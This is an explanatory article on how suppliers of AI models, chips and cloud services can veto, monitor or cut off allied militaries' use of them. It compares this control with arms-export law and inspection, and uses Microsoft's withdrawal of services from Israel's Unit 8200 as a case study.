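# Supplier control over allied military use of exported AI models, chips and cloud services

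## What a supplier of military AI can control after the sale

Supplier control over military AI is the power of a company or government that provides AI to a foreign armed force to decide, after delivery, how that force uses it. Weapons exporters have long claimed similar power, usually by making buyers promise who will hold the weapons and what they will be used for. The issue now arises with AI because the armed forces of NATO members and other American allies increasingly depend on models, chips and cloud services sold by foreign companies under foreign law, including some that never leave the seller's premises.

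Most of the AI at issue is general-purpose. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can summarise a report, translate a radio message or write software, so an army can buy the same model as a law firm. Armed forces use such models and more specialised systems to sort intelligence, plan operations, defend computer networks and help choose targets. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) finds that European members of NATO have adopted military AI unevenly, and public accounts of how they use it tend to be short.

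The Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and UK Commando Force already use Cobalt, the British company Arondite's AI platform for coordinating missions. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), a new £3.1 million contract will let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers in and out without replacing the underlying systems. In November 2026, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own) during an exercise, with help from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, as Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

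Mistakes do the most harm in targeting. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write that American and Israeli forces are using AI to identify and select targets in the war with Iran. They also describe an American strike on a school that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. Reportedly, an algorithm picked the target and the people overseeing it missed the error. If an ally made the same mistake with an imported model, the company that supplied the model and the government that allowed the sale would have to answer for their part, which is one reason a supplier might want a say in how the model is used.

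### Who the supplier is and what it can keep

"Supplier" can mean the company that provides the chips, cloud capacity or model, or the government with legal power over that company. Either may act without the other. In April 2026 OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes allies, the English-speaking countries that share intelligence with the United States, on a cybersecurity model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the company was offering the model under a tiered access programme, so it decided which customers belonged in which tier. Governments control companies through law. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

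It can be unclear which government has that legal power. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared where AI companies have their headquarters with where production and operations take place. Companies based in Switzerland account for nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies account for one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither connection alone establishes government control. So if an allied ministry rents computers in an American company's data centre in the ministry's own country, that country's courts have jurisdiction over the machines and US regulators have jurisdiction over their owner.

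A supplier of either kind may hold three powers. A veto is a right to forbid a particular use in advance. A monitoring right allows the supplier to check, after delivery, how the buyer uses an item or where the buyer keeps it. A cut-off is the withdrawal of a service, model or supply once the buyer depends on it; the press often calls it a "kill switch".

One published agreement contains all three. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms under which the US military may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but not for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. To check compliance, OpenAI delivers the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them, and keeps security-cleared employees involved. It could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. The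 agreement is good evidence of what a company can write into a contract but, because the customer is the company's own government, rather weak evidence of what it would ask of an ally or what an ally would accept.

A supplier can veto or monitor a customer's operations only if the contract gives it that right, but it can stop serving the customer without any such right, and may do so for reasons unrelated to war. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that the leading AI companies are borrowing far ahead of their earnings and that some platforms could go out of business, although they think it more likely that another firm would buy them.

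### One ministry, four forms of export

In a hypothetical case, the defence ministry of a mid-sized allied country intercepts far more radio and telephone messages than its linguists can read. It wants its analysts to be able to ask, in plain words, which of last week's messages mention moving fuel to a certain depot, and to receive translations of those messages. The ministry could obtain this capability from abroad in four ways.

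The ministry can buy AI chips, the specialised processors that run models, and install them in its own building. It can rent these processors in a cloud company's data centre and load software of its choice. It can pay for a hosted model, so that its computers send messages over a network to the provider's machines and receive answers. Or it can obtain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model itself, possibly on an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but for other models the company would have to hand them over under contract.

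| Form | What the ministry has | What stays in the supplier's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors in its own building | The company keeps software updates, repairs and the next order. The government keeps whatever conditions it attached to the export. |
| Rented cloud capacity | An account on another company's machines | The company owns the machines and can close the account. Its government can order it to do so. |
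| Hosted model | Answers to its questions | The company keeps the model itself, the filters on it and the records of use, and can refuse any request. Its government can order the service to stop. |
| Downloaded weights | A complete working copy | The company keeps licence terms on paper and all later versions. Its government can hold back later versions but has no practical means of retrieving the copy. |

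Real purchases combine these forms, since an AI system needs both a model and chips to run it on. If a ministry downloads a model's weights and runs them in a rented data centre, nobody can take back the weights, but the data centre's operator can close the ministry's account.

A company that sells chips has difficulty knowing how they are used. A processor that sorts intercepted messages one day can help plan air strikes the next, with no visible change. American officials have had trouble establishing even where exported chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. US policymakers increasingly favour location verification, which covers methods for determining where a chip is. In the case of the invented ministry, this would show whether the chips are still in the building,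 but not whether they are being used to search messages.

A company has far more control over a model it hosts. Every search passes through its machines, so it can remotely tighten a filter or retire the version that the ministry tested. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that a government order can also remove a hosted model at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy for the customer. The company has much less control if the ministry holds the weights, because whoever holds them can train out any refusals the company trained into the model.

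### How this differs from a delivered shell or aircraft

An artillery shell still works if its exporter stops approving of the war. The exporter's influence comes from the conditions it set before delivery and the buyer's wish to order more. An aircraft keeps its buyer dependent for longer because it needs spare parts and software updates, but an air force that loses its supplier can normally keep flying for a while on its existing stocks.

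A buyer cannot stockpile a hosted model, so the supplier can end access at any time by refusing further requests. Ukraine has experienced a similar cutoff with another kind of service. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) reports that the Trump administration suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October 2026, in particular early warnings of ballistic missiles. Ukraine kept the weapons it already had, but could not receive warnings unless someone continued to send them. Woodward and Rogoyski contrast this sort of control with the Cold War system, under which Western governments restricted the sale of machines and blueprints to the Soviet bloc, and describe a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships".

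A supplier has less control over copied model weights than over a shell. A gunner can fire a shell only once, whereas a file of weights can run on a thousand computers and each further copy costs almost nothing. The United States faced this problem in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Knowledge of the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software, industry objected, and by 2000 Washington had dismantled most of the restrictions. A copied model does become outdated as newer models improve, so the supplier can still apply pressure by withholding the next version. This is the only form of pressure it has left, and it works slowly.

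### Who has the models and the computing power

These powers matter more because an ally has few other sellers to turn to. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The estimate, dated October 2026, rests on customs records. China also had only three of the sixty largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

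Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share alone at roughly a quarter. These figures measure who owns the chips, whereas the 72 per cent above measures which country they are in. An American company's data centre in Finland therefore counts towards the company's share of ownership and Finland's share by location. Neither measure shows who uses the chips, because customers reach many of them from abroad through the cloud, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, and our ministry's intercepts could well end up on a server in Virginia.

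Woodward and Rogoyski take their figures on models from an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, and the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. That is somewhat more than the sum of Epoch AI's shares for the two countries, and machines that American companies own in other countries may explain part of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts more widely, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. It also attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power to chips from the American company Nvidia.

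The invented ministry would probably buy mostly from American suppliers: chips from Nvidia, cloud capacity from one of the five large American owners, and a hosted model from an American company, since a NATO member is very unlikely to send intercepted messages to a server in Beijing. Downloaded weights are the exception, because their leading developers are now Chinese, among them Moonshot and Alibaba. Nobody in China can switch off a copy that runs on the ministry's own machines, but the ministry would have to vet what it had downloaded.

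It would also give up some capability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by British and American government institutes in July 2026, in which models attempted a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. On average, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and ordinary customers do not get the models in that state. Searching messages is much easier, and a model some months behind would probably do it well enough. A ministry that needed to defend its networks against attackers using the best models would have more reason to worry about the gap.

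### Four positions

People who accept these facts still disagree about how suppliers should use their powers. Some want exporting governments to treat advanced AI as they treat weapons, requiring the buyer to promise a particular use, accept inspection and ask before changing that use. Others want the companies to set the limits, because those who build and run a model can write restrictions into the software as well as the contract, which is roughly how OpenAI defends its terms. A third group thinks an ally's own law should decide what its forces do, and that suppliers should sell for any lawful use without adding conditions. Some in allied countries want no foreign supplier to be able to switch anything off. ICDS argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States. *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (Tinline, 2026) argues that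 Britain can develop its own capabilities without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance.

Four questions about supplier control are disputed. The first is what the law covers, since government consent means little if export rules do not apply to a model that an ally uses over a network. The second is what a supplier can see, because it must take the buyer's word on any limit that nobody can check. The third is whether restrictions change what armed forces do or merely send them to a different seller. The fourth is whether allies can agree on terms before a ministry builds its intelligence work around a service that somebody else can stop.

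## The case for government consent and inspection, as with exported weapons

An allied army that buys Stinger missiles from the US government needs US consent to give them to a neighbouring country or use them for a purpose outside the sale agreement. US officials may also visit the depot and count the missiles. Some people want exporting governments to have similar rights over military AI, because software that helps choose a target can do as much harm as a missile.

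Few of them spell out what this would mean for an ally. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests that states declare which military uses of AI should trigger export controls, and gives fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. He would also extend controls on military end use to high-risk destinations, where a buyer might misuse a model or commit grave violations with its help. Most allies would not count as high-risk. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), made by a group of organisations and individuals, makes no exception for allies. It calls on states to stop exporting AI systems that generate targets, and to withhold language models from military decision-making until genuine accountability and human control are possible. The statement calls for governments to refuse these exports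 rather than supervise their use, but a government needs the power to license exports before it can refuse them.

The argument in Washington is more often about leverage. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to treat AI exports as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He was talking about companies, not allied armies, but a government that can stop a company's exports can also attach conditions to them.

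The best argument for requiring consent is that one model has many uses. Suppose a ministry buys a model to search intercepted messages and a year later connects it to a system that proposes targets. No new shipment crosses a border, so the officials who licensed the original sale would have no occasion to review it. Under the kind of agreement that covers missiles, the ministry would have promised to use the model for a particular purpose and would have to ask the supplier's government before changing it. A company could put the same promise in its contract, but it competes for the ministry's business and has no embassy to investigate reports of misuse. Allies have also accepted such terms on American weapons since the 1960s, and they depend on those weapons at least as much as they depend on AI.

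Consent would also give officials more choices when something goes wrong. The June 2026 order against Anthropic kept two models offline for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs a step between inaction and a shutdown. With an agreed purpose and a procedure for breaches, officials could ask the ministry for an explanation, hold back its next purchase or suspend one use while the rest continued.

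Supporters of government consent have to fix a flaw in the comparison with weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against regulating AI as a single "weapon" in isolation, because armed forces combine models with sensors, databases and other software. It recommends that states concentrate on the applications that most endanger civilians. A consent rule based on this advice would have to apply to specific uses, whereas arms control mostly starts from a list of objects.

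### What the buyer of American weapons promises

Most suppliers of advanced AI are American, so the American arms rules are the most likely model. When the US government itself sells weapons, the Arms Export Control Act applies. The U.S. Code's *Purposes for which military sales or leases by the United States are authorized* permits sales to friendly countries solely for internal security, legitimate self-defence, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, collective action requested by the United Nations or consistent with its Charter, and, in less developed countries, public works and development. These purposes exclude very little, since almost any ally at war will say it is defending itself, although a particular agreement may set narrower ones.

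The U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* requires a buyer of U.S. weapons to agree to guard them about as well as the United States would. The buyer must also agree not to transfer them outside its own government, or use them for a purpose other than the one for which they were supplied, unless the President consents. The President may not approve a transfer to a country that the United States would not supply directly. Congress usually has 30 days to block a large transfer by joint resolution, or 15 if the recipient is NATO, one of its members or one of five close partners.

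A substantial breach makes the buyer ineligible for American credit and further cash sales if the President or Congress formally finds one. The President can let cash sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm US security, unless Congress objects by joint resolution. Agreements made since November 1999 must also give the United States the right to verify credible reports of misuse. The law therefore already lets the United States veto new uses, monitor use and cut off future sales, but it provides no means of disabling what the buyer already has.

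When a company sells the weapons, it needs a licence from the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). For classified items and the most sensitive equipment, the department first requires form DSP-83, the American version of an end-user certificate. The foreign recipient, the end user and the exporting company all sign it, and the department may ask the buyer's government to sign too. They promise not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the equipment outside the named country, or to any other person, without the department's written approval. A separate ITAR rule requires written approval before anyone transfers a licensed item to a new end user or destination, or puts it to a new end use.

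Allies ask Washington for consent to transfer American-made weapons, and it often agrees. Between February 2022 and June 2023 it authorised transfers from 14 partner nations to Ukraine, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024).

The United States has also relaxed the rules for allies. Sellers of foreign-made weapons can transfer some American components inside them to NATO governments without prior consent if they notify the United States within 30 days. Since 2024, most defence trade with Britain and Australia has needed no licence. An AI regime that copied the arms rules would therefore be less strict for allies than for other buyers.

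### Inspection after delivery

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program monitors weapons that the US government sells or gives to other countries. Most items get routine checks. A shorter list, including Stinger and Javelin missiles and some night-vision devices, gets enhanced monitoring because the technology is sensitive, easy to steal or divert, or would do serious damage if lost. In peacetime, American staff must inventory these items by serial number within 90 days of arrival and every year after that, and assess the security of the buildings that hold them.

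The State Department checks commercial arms sales through its Blue Lantern programme. Before a licence is issued, embassy staff check that the buyer exists and that the order makes sense, and they sometimes visit after delivery to see whether the goods arrived. The department typically makes a few hundred checks a year, against tens of thousands of licence applications, and chooses the cases that look suspicious. This is a reasonable way to catch front companies. But an allied defence ministry is seldom hard to identify, and the programme offers less guidance on what to do if such a customer later changes how it uses the goods.

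European exporters rely on different controls. Britain asks the end user for a signed undertaking but relies mainly on the decision before export, when officials apply a set of licensing criteria. *Palantir, the arms trade and the militarisation of AI* (2026), by the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), cites one criterion on the buyer's record in humanitarian law and another on whether it has pursued a territorial claim by force. CAAT argues that both should count against the United States, which has bought £5.1 billion of British weapon components and military equipment since 2020. The criteria apply to allies, but Britain has shown no sign of refusing exports to the United States, its closest ally.

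In 2017, Germany began checking exported weapons after delivery, starting with a visit to India. The buyer agrees in its end-use certificate to let German officials inspect the weapons on site, and if it later refuses, Germany may deny licences for future exports to it. However, the programme excludes EU and NATO members and a few countries that Germany treats like NATO members, so it is not a precedent for inspecting allies.

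Switzerland has been stricter with friendly countries. Buyers of Swiss war material have generally had to declare that they will not re-export it without permission, and Swiss officials have visited some of them to check. In 2022 Germany asked to send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft guns. Switzerland refused because its neutrality law barred it from supplying a country at war. Germany kept its promise even though it cared a great deal about the war, which is good evidence that an ally will honour a retransfer rule even when that hinders its own aims. The promise was also easy to check, since the transfer would have been public and the ammunition had a known origin.

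### The argument from legal duty

Some supporters believe international law obliges governments to require consent and inspection. Under Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, a government must refuse an export if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, consider ways to reduce the risk, and refuse if an "overriding" risk remains. The treaty encourages the government to reassess if it learns something relevant after granting the licence.

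Lawyers dispute what "knows" means. In a note on these articles, Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, lists the possible meanings, from full awareness through wilful blindness to recklessness or even negligence. If deliberately not asking counts as knowledge, a government gains nothing by declining to inspect. If only full awareness counts, an inspection can create the liability that the government wants to avoid.

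The Arms Trade Treaty hardly applies to AI for now. It covers eight categories of conventional arms, their ammunition and their parts, so it does not cover a model that translates radio messages. Guidance software for a missile might qualify as a component, but Control Arms (2026), in summaries for the treaty's August 2026 conference, counts only 53 member states that regulate parts and components. At working-group meetings earlier in the year, the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, pointed out that the treaty also omits uncrewed vessels, which are much closer to conventional weapons than a language model is. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

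A broader rule does bind the United States. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for that help if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been unlawful for the helper. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. It applies to any kind of help, so it could cover a hosted model as well as a bomb. Lawyers disagree about whether the helping state must also intend to facilitate the unlawful act. If it must, few exporters would meet the condition. Brockmann also cites the duty under the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law, but notes that states have never codified which military uses of AI pose an overriding risk.

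These duties are arguably stronger for a continuing service than for a single delivery. If an American company is still answering an ally's targeting queries after credible reports of unlawful strikes, the US government knows more than it did at the time of sale and can still act.

British judges have had to consider how far such duties bind a government in practice. In September 2024 the British government suspended licences for items that Israel might use in Gaza, after concluding that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the government exempted F-35 fighter parts that it could not identify as destined for Israel. Many such parts go into a shared stock, the Global Spares Pool. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

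The High Court rejected all 13 of Al-Haq's grounds in June 2025. According to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, the judges declined to examine whether the decision complied with international law. GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel* reports that they accepted that the minister faced a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the F-35 programme. The Court of Appeal (2025) refused permission to appeal on 12 November, and Al-Haq's lawyers say in GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses permission to challenge decision* (2025) that they cannot take the case further through the courts. Al-Haq points out that the judges did not find the exports lawful under international law, only that they could not decide the question.

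Both sides can use this case. A government judged a partner's conduct in war and withdrew licences because of it, which is the purpose of the consent system. It then exempted parts for the aircraft that was dropping bombs, and no court would overturn the exemption. Campaigners in CAAT's *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal* (2025) complain that the government set no upper limit on the violations it would tolerate.

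The obstacle was partly practical. Britain argued that it could not stop parts from reaching Israel without disrupting every other F-35 operator. A company that hosts a model can identify each customer and close one account without cutting off the others. The problem would return if several allies shared one system, as NATO members do with some intelligence software.

### What the inspectors count

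The main criticism of the arms system is that its inspections mostly show where a weapon is, not how the buyer uses it. Golden Sentry's official purpose includes ensuring proper use, but its enhanced checks consist of counting items by serial number and assessing storerooms, and it has struggled even with the counting.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined American-made items in Ukraine that required enhanced monitoring, worth at least $1.699 billion. On 2 June 2023, serial-number counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of them, or 59 per cent. In a sample of 303 items, American staff had counted 15 in Ukraine and 47 outside it, and Ukrainian personnel had counted 73. The embassy office had too few people and could not travel freely, and the Pentagon had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022.

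The Pentagon replied that it had no evidence of illicit diversion, according to AFP's *Pentagon inspector points to shortfall in Ukraine weapons tracking* (2024). This offers little reassurance, because the inspector general had not investigated whether diversion had happened, and missing weapons can go unnoticed if nobody has counted them. A better defence is that the system improved under very hard conditions. After Ukrainian troops began reporting their own stocks and scanning barcodes, the share of items overdue for inventory fell from 87 per cent in February 2023 to 60 per cent in June.

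Complete records would still not have shown what the Ukrainians fired the missiles at. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into that question for the war in Yemen. According to GAO's *Yemen* (2022), Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received at least $54.6 billion in military support through the Pentagon between fiscal years 2015 and 2021. Despite several reports that their airstrikes had caused extensive civilian harm in Yemen, the Pentagon had not reported any possible misuse, and the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any.

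The legal powers existed, and Just Security's *Assessing Civilian Casualties Linked to U.S.-Made Weapons in Yemen* notes that the State Department must tell Congress promptly when it learns of unauthorised use. But WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022) reported that officers at US Central Command told GAO auditors they did not know how American officials in the two countries would get the information to judge whether a strike had hit a legitimate target. The State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion and said it had supplied documents showing oversight, but GAO read them and did not change its view.

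In August 2023 the State Department issued guidance under which officials analyse each new report of civilian harm from American-supplied weapons and decide on a response, and GAO closed its recommendation on this as implemented. GAO's three other recommendations were still open in spring 2026, including one that the Pentagon write its own guidance for reporting misuse. Officials said in February 2026 that this guidance was still under review.

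A conference report by the Forum on the Arms Trade (2024), a network of arms-control experts, recommends going further by defining end-use monitoring in law and policy to include investigating whether a buyer has violated human rights or humanitarian law. President Biden took a step in that direction in February 2024 with a memorandum requiring assurances from recipients of American arms. *President Biden Issues Memorandum Requiring Assurances from Recipients of U.S. Military Aid* (2024) explains that the memorandum created no new obligations on how recipients could use the weapons. The Trump administration rescinded it a year later.

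The critics are therefore right about what the inspectors have done so far. Part of the reason is that a fired missile leaves its supplier no record of the target. The other part is officials' reluctance, since the State Department could have opened investigations into Yemen with the reports it already had. AI might solve the problem of missing records, because some forms of AI produce detailed ones, but it would not make officials more willing to confront a valued ally.

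### What could carry over to each form of export

The same certificate could go with all four forms of export, since it is easy to ask a ministry to sign a statement of purpose. The forms differ in whether anyone could tell if the ministry violated it.

| Form | What could carry over | What could not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Certificates, consent to resale, serial numbers and visits to the building | Any check on what the chips compute |
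| Rented cloud capacity | Certificates, consent before sharing the account, suspension of one customer | Site visits that reveal use, since the machines look alike whatever they run |
| Hosted model | Certificates that name uses, consent to new ones, suspension of a single use | Counts of stock, because the ministry holds none |
| Downloaded weights | Certificates and retransfer promises, if a company hands over the weights under contract | Counts, recall and any reliable way to find copies |

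Chips are the closest match to missiles because they are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They distinguish between checks on where chips are, who has them and whether the owner is using them for prohibited purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current chip controls assume that someone can verify use after the sale but provide no way to do so. A serial number would help catch a ministry that resold its chips, but resale is not the main worry about an ally.

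Governments could still sign weapons-style consent and inspection agreements for model weights, but the agreements would do little to control them. A ministry could honestly promise not to pass on the weights, and a careless contractor could still copy them in an afternoon. Open-weight models have no buyer to sign such an agreement. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that export controls on these models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government that wants a say over weights therefore has to decide before release.

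Opinion is most sharply divided over hosted models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, with serial numbers, storage sites and visits, and that a cloud service has none of them. It was criticising the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which required the company to tell foreigners from Americans among a vast number of users who had registered with little more than an email address. That difficulty mostly disappears when the customer is a defence ministry with a contract. An article in Just Security raises a more lasting objection, that American export rules suit discrete transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model produces new output on demand. Licensing each answer would be absurd, so consent would have to cover kinds of use, such as translation or target selection.

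Inspectors of a hosted model would read its usage records, and might learn much more about use than inspectors have under Golden Sentry. Allies would find that harder to accept. A ministry that lets American officers count its missiles reveals how many it has, but one that lets them read its searches reveals whom it is eavesdropping on. The ministry might tolerate a narrower right, under which the company would report only that the ministry had begun a kind of use its certificate doesn't cover. The exporting government would then depend on the company to notice the change and be willing to report its own customer.

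## The case for limits set by the companies

If an exporting government has to rely on the company hosting a model to notice misuse, the company could act on that misuse itself. Some human rights lawyers, campaigners and company employees think AI and cloud companies should decide which military uses they will not support, put those limits in their contracts and enforce them against every customer, including their own country's allies.

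One reason for developers to set limits is that they know how their products fail. For an Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) spoke to an Israeli intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can make up text that nobody said. A ministry can test such a model on its own messages, but the developer has usually seen it fail for many more customers. Anthropic said it refused the Pentagon certain uses partly because today's AI cannot do them safely.

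The argument from expertise applies only to uses that go wrong because the product performs them badly. People who object to mass surveillance would object more strongly if the transcription system it used never made a mistake, because the surveillance would be more effective.

Supporters of company-set limits rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuse, and companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not the state does its part. In armed conflict, companies should also respect humanitarian law. They should practise due diligence, which means continually finding out how their business might harm people, acting on what they find and reporting on it.

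How much a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop doing so. If a customer does the harm and the company's product is only linked to it, the company should use its influence over the customer to try to stop it, seek more influence if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. It should also weigh the harm that leaving might do. A cloud company that rents ordinary storage to an army is probably only linked to what the army keeps there. The argument that it contributes is much stronger if its engineers help design a custom system for the purpose.

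The principles are not binding law, but many companies have adopted them. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, describes the company's human rights programme as aligned with them. Critics can therefore hold Microsoft to a standard it chose.

Supporters of company limits also doubt that governments will act against their allies, and the American record on Yemen and the British exemption for F-35 parts support that doubt. Berger (2025), who once clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, makes a similar argument about surveillance in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*. Berger argues that officials seldom question a measure that promises more security and that courts in many democracies defer to them, which makes technology companies uniquely important as an outside check.

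### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented attempt by a company to enforce such a limit on an ally's armed forces involves Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, which does roughly the same work as the US National Security Agency.

An Associated Press (AP) investigation published in February 2025, based on internal company data and interviews, found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI at nearly 200 times the rate just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 the military had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes. An intelligence officer said the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with the Israeli military,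 which did not need one because it bought OpenAI's models through Azure.

Microsoft at first declined to comment. In an unsigned statement on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. The company admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines. It did not name the outside firm or release its report. It also would not tell the AP whether the investigators had consulted the Israeli military (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

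On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more precise account. Unit 8200 had concluded that the military's own servers could not store the phone calls of the whole Palestinian population, about 3 million people in the West Bank and 2.3 million in Gaza. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* reports that work on a customised, segregated area of Azure began after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. The unit began storing calls there in 2022. By July 2025, Berger notes, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

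Intelligence sources told reporters that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit meant to store.

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy. On 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian's report, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The review was still going on, but Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had already found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

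One objection is that Microsoft enforced its rule only after journalists had investigated. Its first review found nothing, and its second found evidence once reporters had told it where to look. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without opening its customer's files. If Unit 8200's officers had not talked to reporters, the unit would presumably still have its archive on Azure. This kind of enforcement falls hardest on countries where reporters investigate and officials talk to them, and those countries are not usually the worst offenders.

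Supporters can reply that police and tax inspectors rely on tips too. They can also point out that the second review, by Covington, used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, many of which must have existed when the company announced in May that it had found nothing. Those records could not show that the files contained phone calls, but they could show that an intelligence unit was storing an enormous amount of data in Europe, which ought to have prompted questions. The failure in May therefore looks at least partly like poor diligence, which a company can correct.

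### Which rule, and which services

Smith justified the decision on the principle that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. He added that the company's standard terms prohibit such use. He did not cite a clause, and it is difficult to find one that fits.

The August 2026 version of Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy, which covers all its online services, does not mention surveillance. The only terms that could plausibly apply to an archive of phone calls are broad bans on using a service in ways the law prohibits or "to violate the rights of others". Microsoft's separate code of conduct for AI services bans unlawful surveillance, and ongoing surveillance of an individual without that person's consent. The code could cover the automatic transcription of intercepted calls, but not plain storage.

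Taken literally, the consent clause would forbid much of what any signals-intelligence agency does, since the people it wiretaps don't consent. The invented ministry that wants to search intercepted messages for mentions of fuel could be in breach from the start. Microsoft evidently does not apply the clause literally, because it still sells the Israeli ministry AI services, including language translation. It seems to apply a narrower rule against *mass* surveillance of *civilians*. A customer would be more likely to learn that rule from Smith's message than from the contract, and nobody has defined "mass".

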